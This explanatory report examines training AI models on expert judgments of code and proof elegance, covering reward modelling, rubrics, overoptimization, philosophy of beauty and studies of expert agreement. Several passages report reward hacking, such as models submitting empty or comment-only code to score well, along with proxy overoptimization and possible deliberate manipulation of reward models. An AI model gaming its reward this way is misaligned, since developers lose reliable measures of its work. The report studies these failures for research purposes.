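# Training Models on Expert Judgments of Elegance, Clarity and Maintainability

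## How a judgment of elegance or maintainability becomes a training signal

An aesthetic judgment of technical work is an expert's graded opinion of how elegant, clear, readable or maintainable it is, separate from whether it is correct. Programmers form such opinions when they review each other's code, and mathematicians do when they referee proofs. AI developers can turn these opinions into a reward, a number that training pushes a model to increase. Developers have usually rewarded code for correctness alone, by running the model's program against a set of tests and counting the passes.

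A small task shows what that count leaves out. It comes from FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, built with the help of open-source developers. A C++ project prints warnings from many places in its code. The model must write one helper function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that sends each warning to the standard error stream with the prefix "warning:", and must then use the helper everywhere. Some warnings run over several lines. In simplified form, here is a clean way to print one:

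```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option strips identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may refuse the file.\n";
```

And here is a tangled way:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option strips identifiers.\n";
std::cerr     << "Other tools may refuse the file.\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` is the standard error stream, so both versions print the same text in the same place. Both pass any test that compares the program's output, and both get a reward of 1 if the reward is the share of tests passed. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings to a log file, the clean version keeps working, while the tangled one sends half its message to the file and half to the screen. The FrontierCode task requires the clean version. Claude Opus 4.8, the best-scoring model when the benchmark came out in June 2026, consistently wrote the tangled one.

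### Terms and experts

Correctness means that code does what its user asked for, or that a proof establishes its claim. Robustness means that work stays correct when inputs, requirements or the surrounding code change. Both snippets above are correct today, but only the clean one is robust to a change in the helper.

Readability is how easily a person can follow code. Maintainability is broader and covers how easily other people can understand code and safely change it. The tangled snippet is readable but hard to maintain. Many studies nonetheless measure the two together. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving machine-written code, starts from the international software-quality standard ISO/IEC 25010 and groups naming, structure, complexity, idiomatic style and documentation under one heading, readability and maintainability.

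Clarity, the counterpart of maintainability for explanations and proofs, is how easily the intended reader follows the reasoning. Elegance is harder to define. Mathematicians tend to use the word for proofs that take a short or unexpected route with little machinery, and often for proofs that make clear why the theorem holds. Programmers use it for code that solves a problem simply, without many special cases. Elegance and clarity can conflict, since a student may be unable to follow a three-line proof that a specialist admires.

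Who counts as an expert depends on the field. For code, it is usually the maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts and then have to maintain the result. Lu and colleagues recruited more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. For proofs, the experts are research mathematicians who know the area, especially those who referee papers in it. For explanations, they are specialists who can confirm that the content is correct and teachers who know what learners find difficult. In medicine, physicians wrote the grading criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their models on it in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

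### From opinion to number

Experts are too slow to score answers during a training run. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 20,000 medical prompts with 16 sampled answers to each, so a single pass over the data requires 320,000 scores. Developers therefore build a substitute for the expert, which they can do in several ways.

The most common starts from pairwise choices. A judge looks at two answers to the same task and picks the better one, which is easier than placing either on a scale. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 with a close relative in chess ratings, converts the choices into scores. It gives each item *i* a score *r<sub>i</sub>* and sets the probability that a judge prefers *i* to *j* at

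$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Suppose ten maintainers compare the two warning snippets and eight choose the clean one. The best-fitting scores give the clean snippet a 0.8 probability of being chosen, which requires a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, between the two scores. A gap of zero would mean that either snippet is equally likely to be chosen, and a gap of 3 would mean a preference of about 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 1.39 and 0 fit exactly as well as 101.39 and 100. The scores therefore rank the items but don't show whether any of them is good enough. The formula also assumes that each item has one underlying strength and treats disagreement as noise around it. If eight maintainers care about future changes and two care about familiar notation, the fitted scores imply a mild shared preference that none of the ten holds.

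Researchers who use such scores directly as measurements call the method comparative judgement. In training, however, the model will produce answers that no expert has compared, so developers build a reward model to score them. They take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust it until preferred answers score higher than rejected ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard loss, which this fitting minimizes, as the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the judge's choice. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.22 when the preferred answer leads by 1.39, and 1.61 when it trails by 1.39.

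Comparisons can also come from existing code changes instead of a special session with experts. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) mined them from accepted single-file changes in the history of public software projects. They assembled more than 350,000 pairs under five criteria, one of which is readability and maintainability, and trained reward models that score code on whichever criteria the user names. Collecting pairs at this scale leaves some ambiguity, because an accepted change shows that a maintainer was content with the new version, but the reason may have had little to do with the labeled criterion.

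A judge can also rate one answer at a time. As a baseline, Gunjal and colleagues used an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade, to rate each answer from 1 to 10. They rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1 and used it as the reward. Unlike pairwise scores, a rating has an absolute level, but it is useful only if a 7 means the same thing from one answer to the next.

Rubrics try to steady the judgment by splitting it up. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with weights. In the medical experiments a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and in one variant an LLM judge then marked each criterion as met (*c<sub>j</sub>* = 1) or not met (*c<sub>j</sub>* = 0). The reward was the share of the total weight that the answer earned:

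$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Essential criteria had weight 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A rubric for the warning task might list correct output as essential, "every line of a warning goes through the helper" as important, and naming that fits the project as optional. The clean snippet earns the full 2.0. The tangled one fails the helper criterion and earns 1.3, a normalized score of 0.65, so the two programs get different rewards even though their test results were the same. The setup in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also has negative weights, which mark undesirable properties and give credit to answers that avoid them.

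Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one overall rating. In one comparison, models trained this way scored 35.9% on HealthBench questions they had not trained on, against 23.9% for models trained on ratings given without a rubric. Training with rubrics written by physicians gave 34.8%, about the same as training with rubrics that a language model wrote using a reference answer. When the language model had no reference answer, the score was 32.0%. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which probably favors models trained on rubrics, and medical advice is quite different from elegant proofs. Still, the comparison suggests that much of a rubric's value comes from the expert knowledge behind its criteria, whoever writes them.

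The easiest stand-in for an expert's opinion is the output of a static analyzer, a program that checks code against rules without running it. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, used the score from Pylint, a Python analyzer whose findings range from fatal errors to breaches of style conventions. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, tested maintainability with MyPy, which checks how a program handles types of data. The quality reward was 1 if MyPy reported nothing and 0 otherwise. These scores are fast to compute and repeatable, but they stand in for experts only as far as the rules cover what experts care about. MyPy reports a missing type annotation, but an off-the-shelf rule is unlikely to catch the tangled warning, because its fault depends on how someone may later change a function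 in another file.

All of these scores are hard to combine with correctness. In early experiments on security, Yao and colleagues rewarded the model only for a clean analyzer report, and it learned to submit empty code or nothing but comments. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that defeat its purpose. Yao and colleagues then switched to a weighted sum of the analyzer reward and the share of tests passed, with a penalty for code that does not run. A weighted sum can still reward useless code as much as correct code. With equal weights, a tidy stub that runs but fails every test earns 0.5, the same as a fully correct program with one missing annotation.

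A correctness gate counts quality only if the output first passes a correctness check, so quality can't make up for incorrect output. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, recommend gates or filters of this kind after surveying more than 50 papers, and warn against sums in which a quality score can offset failed tests. FrontierCode also uses gates for criteria other than correctness. Its maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, including a few that concern scope or style, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero. The `LOG_WARNING()` criterion is one of the blockers.

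### How training uses the score

Reinforcement learning uses the score in a loop. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward source scores each one, and the algorithm changes the model's parameters so that answers like the high scorers become more likely. The changed model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so that the quantity they maximize is

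$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward, *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the model π has moved from its starting point π<sub>ref</sub>, and a larger β keeps π closer to π<sub>ref</sub>.

In GRPO, a widely used version of the method, an answer's score counts only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. If the reward comes from tests and all 16 answers fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Ouyang and colleagues turned to Pylint largely because their models were in roughly this position on hard problems. The model also learns nothing when all 16 answers pass. A quality score usually still varies in both cases, so the model can learn from the prompt.

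Best-of-*n* draws *n* answers from a model, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model's parameters. Kadam, for instance, drew 4, 8 or 16 programs and ranked them with a score that relied on analyzer findings. Developers can also train the model on the selected answers, a method called rejection sampling.

Each of these procedures searches for high scores, whatever produces them. If judges tend to rate code more highly when it has many comments, the search will tend to favor heavily commented code, even when the comments don't make it better. Comments are then a style proxy, a surface feature that raises the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. If the search goes on long enough, true quality can stop rising or even fall while the score still climbs, which researchers call overoptimization.

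### Why developers want such signals now

Tests are an incomplete source of reward. Paul and colleagues point out that tests work only for self-contained code that a developer can run, while most real code depends on other packages. Language models can write the missing tests, but these are often brittle or wrong.

Models now pass most of the tests there are. The same kind of test is used both to benchmark models and to reward them in training, so benchmark scores are a fair guide to how much room for improvement is left. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that success rates on HumanEval, an early set of short Python problems, rose from single digits to over 95%. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, was meant to be much harder, but Kadam reports that the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026. OpenAI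 had stopped using the benchmark that February because models had increasingly been trained on its problems, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that pass rates on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that an audit then found about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict and failed good work. Others checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers who reviewed the tasks named this second problem as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

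Satisfying experts is much harder than passing tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. In June 2026, the best model scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks, which are graded on both correctness and maintainers' standards. Expert judgment is therefore an obvious source of further improvement for developers whose models already pass the tests.

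### Three questions about the signal

Whether expert judgments make a good training signal depends first on how closely different experts' ratings or rankings agree. If competent maintainers rank the same two programs in opposite orders, a reward model learns either an average of their tastes or the taste of whoever supplied the most labels.

Whether experts' judgments predict correctness and robustness is a question of validity, which is how well a judgment predicts the outcome it is supposed to indicate, such as fewer defects or quicker repairs. Experts could agree perfectly about a house style that is unrelated to defects or repair time.

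Even if well-regarded code turns out to have fewer bugs when people write it with no scorer in mind, that link may not hold after a model has practiced on the scorer thousands of times. Testing this requires a held-out measure, one that played no part in training or selection. For the warning task, a researcher could change `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file and count how many of the model's programs still print their warnings intact.

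## Theoretical arguments for and against trusting elegance

Some physicists have treated beauty as evidence that a theory is true. Paul Dirac thought the foundations of general relativity had to be correct because the theory was so beautiful, even if an observation seemed to disagree with it. He also rejected quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons, because it was "ugly", although by the end of the 1940s its predictions agreed with measurements to within a few parts per million. *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (McAllister, 1996) describes both cases. The second shows the risk of relying on one expert's taste, even a distinguished one's. But fallible evidence can still be useful, and there are serious arguments that elegance carries some information about truth.

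### Short rules and long tables

One argument equates elegance with brevity. Under the minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best explanation *H* of some data *D* is the one that minimizes

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

Here *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to write down the explanation, and *L*(*D*|*H*) is the number of extra bits needed to record whatever it gets wrong.

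Suppose a function takes a whole number from 0 to 15 and returns yes or no. The tests cover inputs 0 to 11, and the correct output is yes only for 0, 4 and 8. One program returns yes if the input is divisible by 4, and specifying a divisor between 1 and 16 takes 4 bits. Another program looks up the output in a table with one entry per input, which takes 16 bits. Both pass all 12 tests, so neither needs extra bits to record errors, and the divisibility rule is preferred because it is 12 bits shorter.

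The reason to trust the shorter program is that there are only 16 divisibility rules, so one is unlikely to match all 12 answers by luck. If the right answers were arbitrary, like coin flips, any one rule would match all 12 with probability 1/4,096, and the chance that at least one of the 16 would match is at most 16/4,096, or 0.4%. A table that matches is no evidence of anything, because any 12 answers are matched by 16 tables, one for each way of filling in the four untested entries. Programmers who dislike long lists of special cases have a similar worry about untested inputs.

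The argument has limits, the first being that simplicity depends on the choice of language. McAllister, following the philosopher Rom Harré, points out that one formula can be simpler than another because it has fewer variables, lower exponents or only whole-number exponents, and that there is no neutral way to choose among these standards. Translating between two programming languages changes a description's length by at most the length of the translator. That difference hardly matters for a large body of data, but it can easily determine which of two 20-line functions counts as simpler.

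Elegance may also have little to do with brevity. Programmers can shorten code until it is hard to read. In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked research mathematicians to rate how well each of 80 adjectives described a proof they had recently read or refereed. Ratings of beauty and simplicity were almost unrelated. The counting argument also doesn't apply to valid proofs, because it is about untested cases and a valid proof has none. Inglis and Aberdein note that an argument must be valid to count as a proof, so mathematicians who call a proof beautiful have usually already accepted that it is correct.

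### Taste as a record of past success

McAllister takes taste seriously for a different reason, which is that experts learn it from results. Scientists judge a theory partly on empirical criteria, such as whether it fits the data and predicts new findings. They also pick up on other features that successful theories have shared, mostly without noticing, such as a form of symmetry or a mechanism they can visualize. In McAllister's model, the aesthetic induction, a community weights each feature in proportion to the success of the theories that have had it. A new theory looks beautiful to the community if it has the features with the most weight.

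Something similar plausibly happens in programming. A maintainer who has spent years tracking down bugs caused by global variables will come to find global variables ugly. That dislike sums up a lot of experience, and it should help predict defects as long as new code fails in the same ways as old code.

The same mechanism can make taste unreliable. The weights depend on the whole record, so a single new success barely changes them and taste lags behind the evidence. Fashions can also reinforce themselves, because a community that likes a feature will adopt more theories that have it, and any that succeed add to its weight. McAllister's example is the nineteenth-century fashion for mechanical models. Mechanics had explained so much that physicists tried to explain electromagnetism with imaginary wheels, rods and springs. In 1884 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that understanding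 a subject in physics meant being able to make a mechanical model of it. The models became excessively intricate, and most physicists gave them up once requiring a mechanical model got in the way of successful theories.

A trained model may find solutions unlike anything in a maintainer's experience, and the aesthetic induction gives no reason to trust the maintainer's aesthetic judgment of them, whether favorable or not. In *The Future Won't Be Pretty*, Stuart (2023) asks a related question, whether ugly scientific experiments designed by AI can be good.

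McAllister concludes that if some aesthetic feature does go with success, learning from the record is at least as likely to find it as any other method, but he saw little evidence that any branch of science had found one yet. Montano (2013) kept the core idea but argued that the model suffers from anomalies and inconsistencies, and revised it using research on emotion. Inglis and Aberdein observe that students, who have seen very little mathematics succeed or fail, can apparently still appreciate the beauty of some arguments. At least part of their taste must therefore come from something other than the record of past success.

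### What experts may mean by "elegant"

Some philosophers doubt that these judgments are about beauty. In *The Phenomenology of Mathematical Beauty*, Rota (1997) argued that mathematicians say "beautiful" when they mean "enlightening". By enlightenment he meant seeing how a theorem relates to other results and why it matters, which a reader can fail to see even after checking every line of the proof. Rota thought mathematicians avoid the word because they dislike concepts that come in degrees, as enlightenment does. Montano has replied that beauty comes in degrees too. Rota also separated elegance from beauty, and held that elegance concerns the presentation of mathematics and is only loosely connected to its content. If elegance is used in that sense, a reward for it would mostly reward presentation.

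The philosopher Cain Todd took the doubt further in 2008, in an argument that *Fitting Feelings and Elegant Proofs* restates. Mathematicians who explain why a proof is elegant tend to mention its economy, rigor or depth, which are also reasons to think it is a good proof. A critic can fault a painting for its symmetry, but it is hard to imagine a mathematician calling a proof ugly because it is simple. Calling a proof elegant may therefore be a masked epistemic judgment, one about knowledge and understanding that only sounds aesthetic. *Fitting Feelings and Elegant Proofs* concludes more mildly that the feeling that a proof is elegant can be truly aesthetic and still help people reason.

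If Rota or Todd is right, that is mostly good for developers, since understanding is worth rewarding. It also gives them a reason to ask experts about understanding directly. For example, they can use a rubric to ask whether a proof makes clear where it uses each assumption. Two experts are more likely to interpret that question the same way than to agree on what "elegant" means.

Kinnear and Inglis tested Rota's view in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*. Undergraduates read Cantor's proof that no list can contain every real number between 0 and 1, and rated how well words such as "striking" and "profound" described it. They then reported how well they understood the proof, answered 12 comprehension questions and summarized the key ideas in at most 40 words for experts to judge. Students who felt they understood the proof gave it moderately higher aesthetic ratings,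 but scores on the questions and summaries were almost unrelated to those ratings.

This is evidence against the simplest version of Rota's view, but it isn't conclusive. Comprehension questions about one proof may not show whether a student sees how that proof fits into the rest of mathematics, and Rota was writing about mathematicians, not students. The study also compared different readers of the same proof, while a reward must compare different proofs.

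### Ease mistaken for truth

Processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in, could explain why beauty was associated with the feeling of understanding but not with the test results. Rolf Reber and colleagues proposed in 2004 that ease feels pleasant and that people attribute the pleasure to whatever they are looking at. People can also mistake this feeling for a sign of correctness. Symmetry, familiarity and repetition make material easier to process, but they don't make an argument valid. Inglis (2026), in *When a proof feels beautiful (Even if you don't completely understand it)*, suggests that a pleasing proof may create a sense of understanding, whether or not that sense is accurate.

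Ease has some value as evidence. *Fitting Feelings and Elegant Proofs* describes a study in which people's feeling of having made an arithmetic error was strongly correlated with real errors. Experts also find different things easy, and may prefer a complex object to a simple one if the complexity helps them see its meaning. In judgments of readability, ease of reading is what judges are supposed to rate, so relying on it is not a bias.

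An elegance rating can mislead a developer who treats it as evidence that the work is correct. Language models can easily produce familiar names, tidy formatting and smooth transitions, whether or not the underlying code works.

### How selection can break a valid score

Even if experts' judgments track quality, a developer who selects strongly for high ratings can end up with poor work. The essay *Beauty in Mathematics* quotes Robert Langlands's warning about a similar problem in mathematics, where people who search for beauty quickly settle for superficial appeal unless they are stern.

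A small model shows how this happens. Let each output have a true value *V* that follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score is *P* = *V* + noise, where the noise is independent and has the same distribution. The correlation between *V* and *P* is then 1/√2, or 0.71, which would be an excellent result for a study of expert judgment. The average value of an output with score *p* is

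$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid P=p] = p \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})} = \frac{p}{2}$$

so half of any high score is luck. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77. Scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winner of a best-of-16 selection scores 2.50 on average and is worth half of that, 1.25. Multiplying 1.77 by the correlation gives the same answer. With 256 draws the gain is 2.83 × 0.71, or 2.00. The score overstates the improvement, but more selection always helps.

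Now suppose that 1% of outputs score 10 but are worth −2. They might be programs with immaculate comments that silently discard errors. Ordinary outputs almost never score as high as 10, so if even one bad output is among the *n*, it wins. For *n* = 16 the chance of having none is 0.99<sup>16</sup>, or 0.851, and the expected value is

$$0.851 \times 1.25 + 0.149 \times (-2) \approx 0.77$$

The same calculation for other values of *n* gives:

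| Outputs drawn (*n*) | Chance of at least one bad output | Value if there is none | Expected value | Average winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.73 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.25 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.66 | −0.1 | 6.5 |
| 256 | 92% | 2.00 | −1.7 | 9.5 |

Expected value peaks at around *n* = 11 and then falls, while the score keeps rising. An ordinary validity study could easily miss this problem. A random sample of 50 outputs has about a 60% chance of containing no bad ones, and the researcher would then find a correlation near 0.71. With bad outputs in their true proportion, the correlation is still about 0.45.

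In this model, an imperfect correctness gate delays the drop in expected value but doesn't prevent it. If the gate catches nine in ten bad outputs, the expected value is about 1.1 when selecting among 256 outputs that pass, and about −1.9 when selecting among 4,096. Reinforcement learning could make this problem worse than best-of-*n* does, because the model learns to produce more of whatever scores well, so the share of bad outputs doesn't stay at 1%.

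### The classic measurement of overoptimization

How often real models produce such outputs is an empirical question. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices in 100,000 comparisons between answers. They then optimized GPT-3-style language models against the proxies and used the gold score as the held-out measure.

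As optimization went on, the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-*n* the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 1.8 for *n* = 16. These curves fit the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

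Gains come faster with a larger α and erode sooner with a larger β. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If the peak came at *n* = 16, for example, the gain would be gone by about *n* = 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of an experiment that went up to 60,000.

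Noise alone can't explain a fall, as the first version of the selection model shows. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline was weaker. More comparisons also helped, but below about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance. That is discouraging when experts are scarce, although newer models may need fewer examples. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model helped no more than stopping training early.

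The design treats the gold model as right by definition, so it leaves out an important source of error in human judges, who sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want. If fluency misleads experts, true quality could peak earlier than the gold score did. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and cautioned that stronger models might break the trends. Today's models are much stronger, so it is safer to rely on the general shape of the curves than on the fitted numbers.

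*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern of overoptimization in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score, the reinforcement learning formula fit well, but a quadratic in *d* fit about as well. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse, so removing one known style proxy may not be enough to fix a judge. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the number of comparisons, so developers can't use the 2022 curves to work out how many expert judgments to buy.

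### Predictions that evidence could test

These accounts have different consequences for things that researchers can measure.

| Account | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | Among programs that pass the same tests, those with fewer special cases fail less often on new inputs | Programs with many special cases do equally well on new inputs |
| Aesthetic induction | Experts who have seen how their past choices turned out predict defects best, and do worse on unfamiliar designs | Novices predict defects as well as veteran maintainers |
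| Rota and Todd | Once readers have rated a proof's rigor and depth and shown how well they understand it, a rating of elegance adds no information | Elegance ratings still differ consistently between proofs that match on all of these |
| Processing fluency | Changing only names or layout changes judgments of correctness | Experts' verdicts on correctness stay the same after cosmetic changes |
| Selection | Under strong enough optimization, held-out quality levels off or falls while the score climbs | Held-out quality keeps rising with the score, however hard developers optimize |

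## Studies of whether experts agree

When mathematicians judge proofs independently, some studies find wide disagreement and others find nearly perfect agreement. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers asked and how they calculated agreement, and the same is true of studies of code. Mathematicians themselves often talk as though they share one sense of beauty. Paul Erdős liked to imagine a book in which God keeps the perfect proof of every theorem, and *Proofs from THE BOOK*, by Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler, collects candidates for it.

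### Rating a single proof

Inglis and Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, to rate how well various adjectives described a proof they had in mind. A factor analysis, which groups adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together, gave four dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. "Beautiful" and "elegant" fell under aesthetics and correlated at 0.75. "Simple" marked the low end of intricacy and was almost unrelated to "beautiful", with a correlation of 0.08. Its correlation with "elegant" was 0.15. Since each mathematician rated a different proof, these figures can't show whether two mathematicians would describe the same proof in the same way.

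In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) gave 112 mathematicians a proof from Aigner and Ziegler's anthology, one that Aigner and Ziegler called "simply the best". The theorem says that if finitely many points in a plane don't all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. Among all lines through two or more of the points, the proof picks the line and the point off it that are closest together. If that line contained three of the points, two of them and the point off the line would give a line and a point that are even closer, which is impossible.

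The mathematicians agreed much less. They rated the proof on four adjectives for each dimension, which gave a score between 4 and 20. On aesthetics, 60.4% of them scored the proof below the midpoint of 12 and 31.5% scored it above. They fell into three clusters. The largest, with 51 people, found the proof attractive, precise, useful and easy to follow. Another 25 found it useful but neither attractive nor precise, and 36 gave it low scores on everything, especially aesthetics. Neither research area nor career stage predicted the scores. Careless answers probably don't explain the disagreement, because each person's four aesthetic ratings tended to be consistent with one another.

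When 194 mathematicians later rated the same proof, their scores again varied widely. This time, about half of them saw a note that the proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*. Pure mathematicians, who are more likely to know the Erdős story, gave the proof an average aesthetic score of 12.69 with the note and 10.55 without it. Applied mathematicians showed no such effect. Some of the agreement that mathematicians notice among their colleagues may therefore be conformity. Developers who collect expert labels should hide authors' names and other judges' scores, or they will overestimate how much the experts agree.

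The rating studies may also exaggerate disagreement. The four adjectives for aesthetics were "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking", so a mathematician who found the proof elegant but not profound could easily give it a low score. Another problem is that a study of one proof can't separate taste from strictness. Suppose that judge *j* gives item *i* the rating

$$x_{ij} = q_i + s_j + e_{ij}$$

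where *q<sub>i</sub>* is the quality that all judges see, *s<sub>j</sub>* is how generous the judge is and *e<sub>ij</sub>* is everything else, including personal taste. With a single item, a spread in generosity looks exactly like disagreement about quality. With two items, *i* and *k*, the judge's generosity cancels:

$$x_{ij} - x_{kj} = (q_i - q_k) + (e_{ij} - e_{kj})$$

It also cancels when a researcher correlates two judges' ratings over many items. To avoid this problem, a study needs several items, which judges can either rate or compare.

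### Comparing several proofs

In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) used comparative judgement to assess a single quality, how well a proof explains why its result holds. They used nine arguments for a school-level proposition: if *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6 = 2*x* − 2, then *x* is 1 or 4. Most rearrange the equation and factor it, in varying detail. Others use a Taylor series, a contradiction, a picture of a cube being reshaped, or a computer calculation that finds solutions very close to 1 and 4. Sixteen mathematicians in Auckland and 22 at Rutgers each judged 20 random pairs, making 760 choices in all.

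To measure agreement, the researchers split the judges at random into two halves, fitted a Bradley–Terry scale to each half, and correlated the two scales. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the correlations. The average, called the split-half reliability, was 0.88 in Auckland and 0.91 at Rutgers, with eight judges in each half, and 0.95 for all the judges together. The Auckland and Rutgers scales correlated at 0.91, and the scales for pure and applied mathematicians at 0.96.

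That is very high agreement, partly because of which proofs were chosen. The picture and the computer calculation, which may not count as proofs, came last with scores of −1.97 and −2.70. Together they account for about two-thirds of the variance among the nine scores. Judges agree more easily when some items are obviously worse than the rest, so reliability would probably be lower among the other seven. The same problem arises in training, because once a correctness gate has removed the failures, the judge has to choose among answers that are much more alike. Mejía Ramos and colleagues also suggest that agreement could be lower for complex proofs or specialized topics, where mathematicians' knowledge differs more.

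Two of the nine proofs used the same argument, but one presented it as a short narrative and the other as a two-column list with every step justified. The narrative scored 1.52, the highest of the nine, and the two-column version scored −0.18. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap of 1.70 means mathematicians would choose the narrative over the two-column version about 85% of the time. Because the argument was the same, the experts' shared preference was at least partly about presentation, even though they had been told to consider which argument best explained the result and not how an audience might receive it. The researchers suspect that the extra detail got in the way for expert readers.

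Mathematicians also show some agreement about beauty when they compare equations in pairs. In one experiment, 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British undergraduates each chose the more beautiful equation in 20 pairs drawn from a set of 20 equations. Split-half reliability, with 12 judges in each half, was 0.72 for both groups of mathematicians and 0.70 for the undergraduates. The British mathematicians' scores for the equations correlated at 0.85 with the Chinese mathematicians' scores and at 0.78 with the undergraduates'. All three groups ranked Euler's identity first. It is probably the most famous equation on the list, so familiarity may explain some of the agreement.

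Shorter equations tended to score higher. For the British mathematicians, ten extra characters lowered the score by 0.89, nearly a quarter of the range. The length of an equation is different from whether a mathematician would call a proof simple, so this result is compatible with the near-zero correlation between "beautiful" and "simple".

Agreement about proofs was a little weaker. When 31 British mathematicians each compared eight pairs drawn from a set of eight proofs, reliability was 0.64. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes ranked first. Five of the eight proofs came from the same anthology as the proof that had divided the raters.

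### Programmers rating code

The best-known readability data come from students. For *Learning a Metric for Code Readability* (2010), Buse and Weimer asked 120 computer science students at the University of Virginia to score 100 Java snippets from 1 to 5. Each snippet contained three simple statements plus any surrounding comments and headers, and the average length was 7.7 lines. The researchers deliberately gave no formal definition of readability because they wanted the students' own intuitions.

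They compared each of the 120 students with the group and averaged the results, using several statistics:

| Statistic | What it measures | Average agreement with the group |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Exact matches with the group's most common score, beyond chance | 0.18 |
| Weighted kappa | The same, with partial credit for near misses | 0.33 |
| Spearman correlation | Similar order, whatever the scores | 0.55 |
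| Pearson correlation | Scores that rise and fall together | 0.56 |

These numbers aren't on a common scale, but the pattern is what we would expect if the students differed in strictness as well as taste. The students agreed moderately about which snippets were more readable, and much less about which deserved a 4. Training on raw scores from many judges mixes the two kinds of difference unless the developer first subtracts each judge's average from that judge's scores.

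Agreement rose with experience, from below 0.5 among first-year students to about 0.6 among third- and fourth-year students. The ten graduate students did not follow this trend. Buse and Weimer thought they might have more diverse backgrounds or more sophisticated opinions, but ten people are too few to tell.

The students disagreed sharply about some snippets. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* reprints one from this dataset that some students rated 5 and others rated 1. It is a few lines of unindented parser code, with names such as `jj_scanpos`. Probably some students liked its brevity, while others objected to the layout and the names.

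The largest of these studies of professionals is *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, 2020). The researchers collected 1,976 ratings from 70 software engineers, quality analysts and researchers, and labeled 519 Java classes from nine projects, each with at least three ratings. Raters used a four-point scale with no neutral option to judge whether the code was easy to read, clear in meaning, complex, in need of splitting up and, overall, maintainable.

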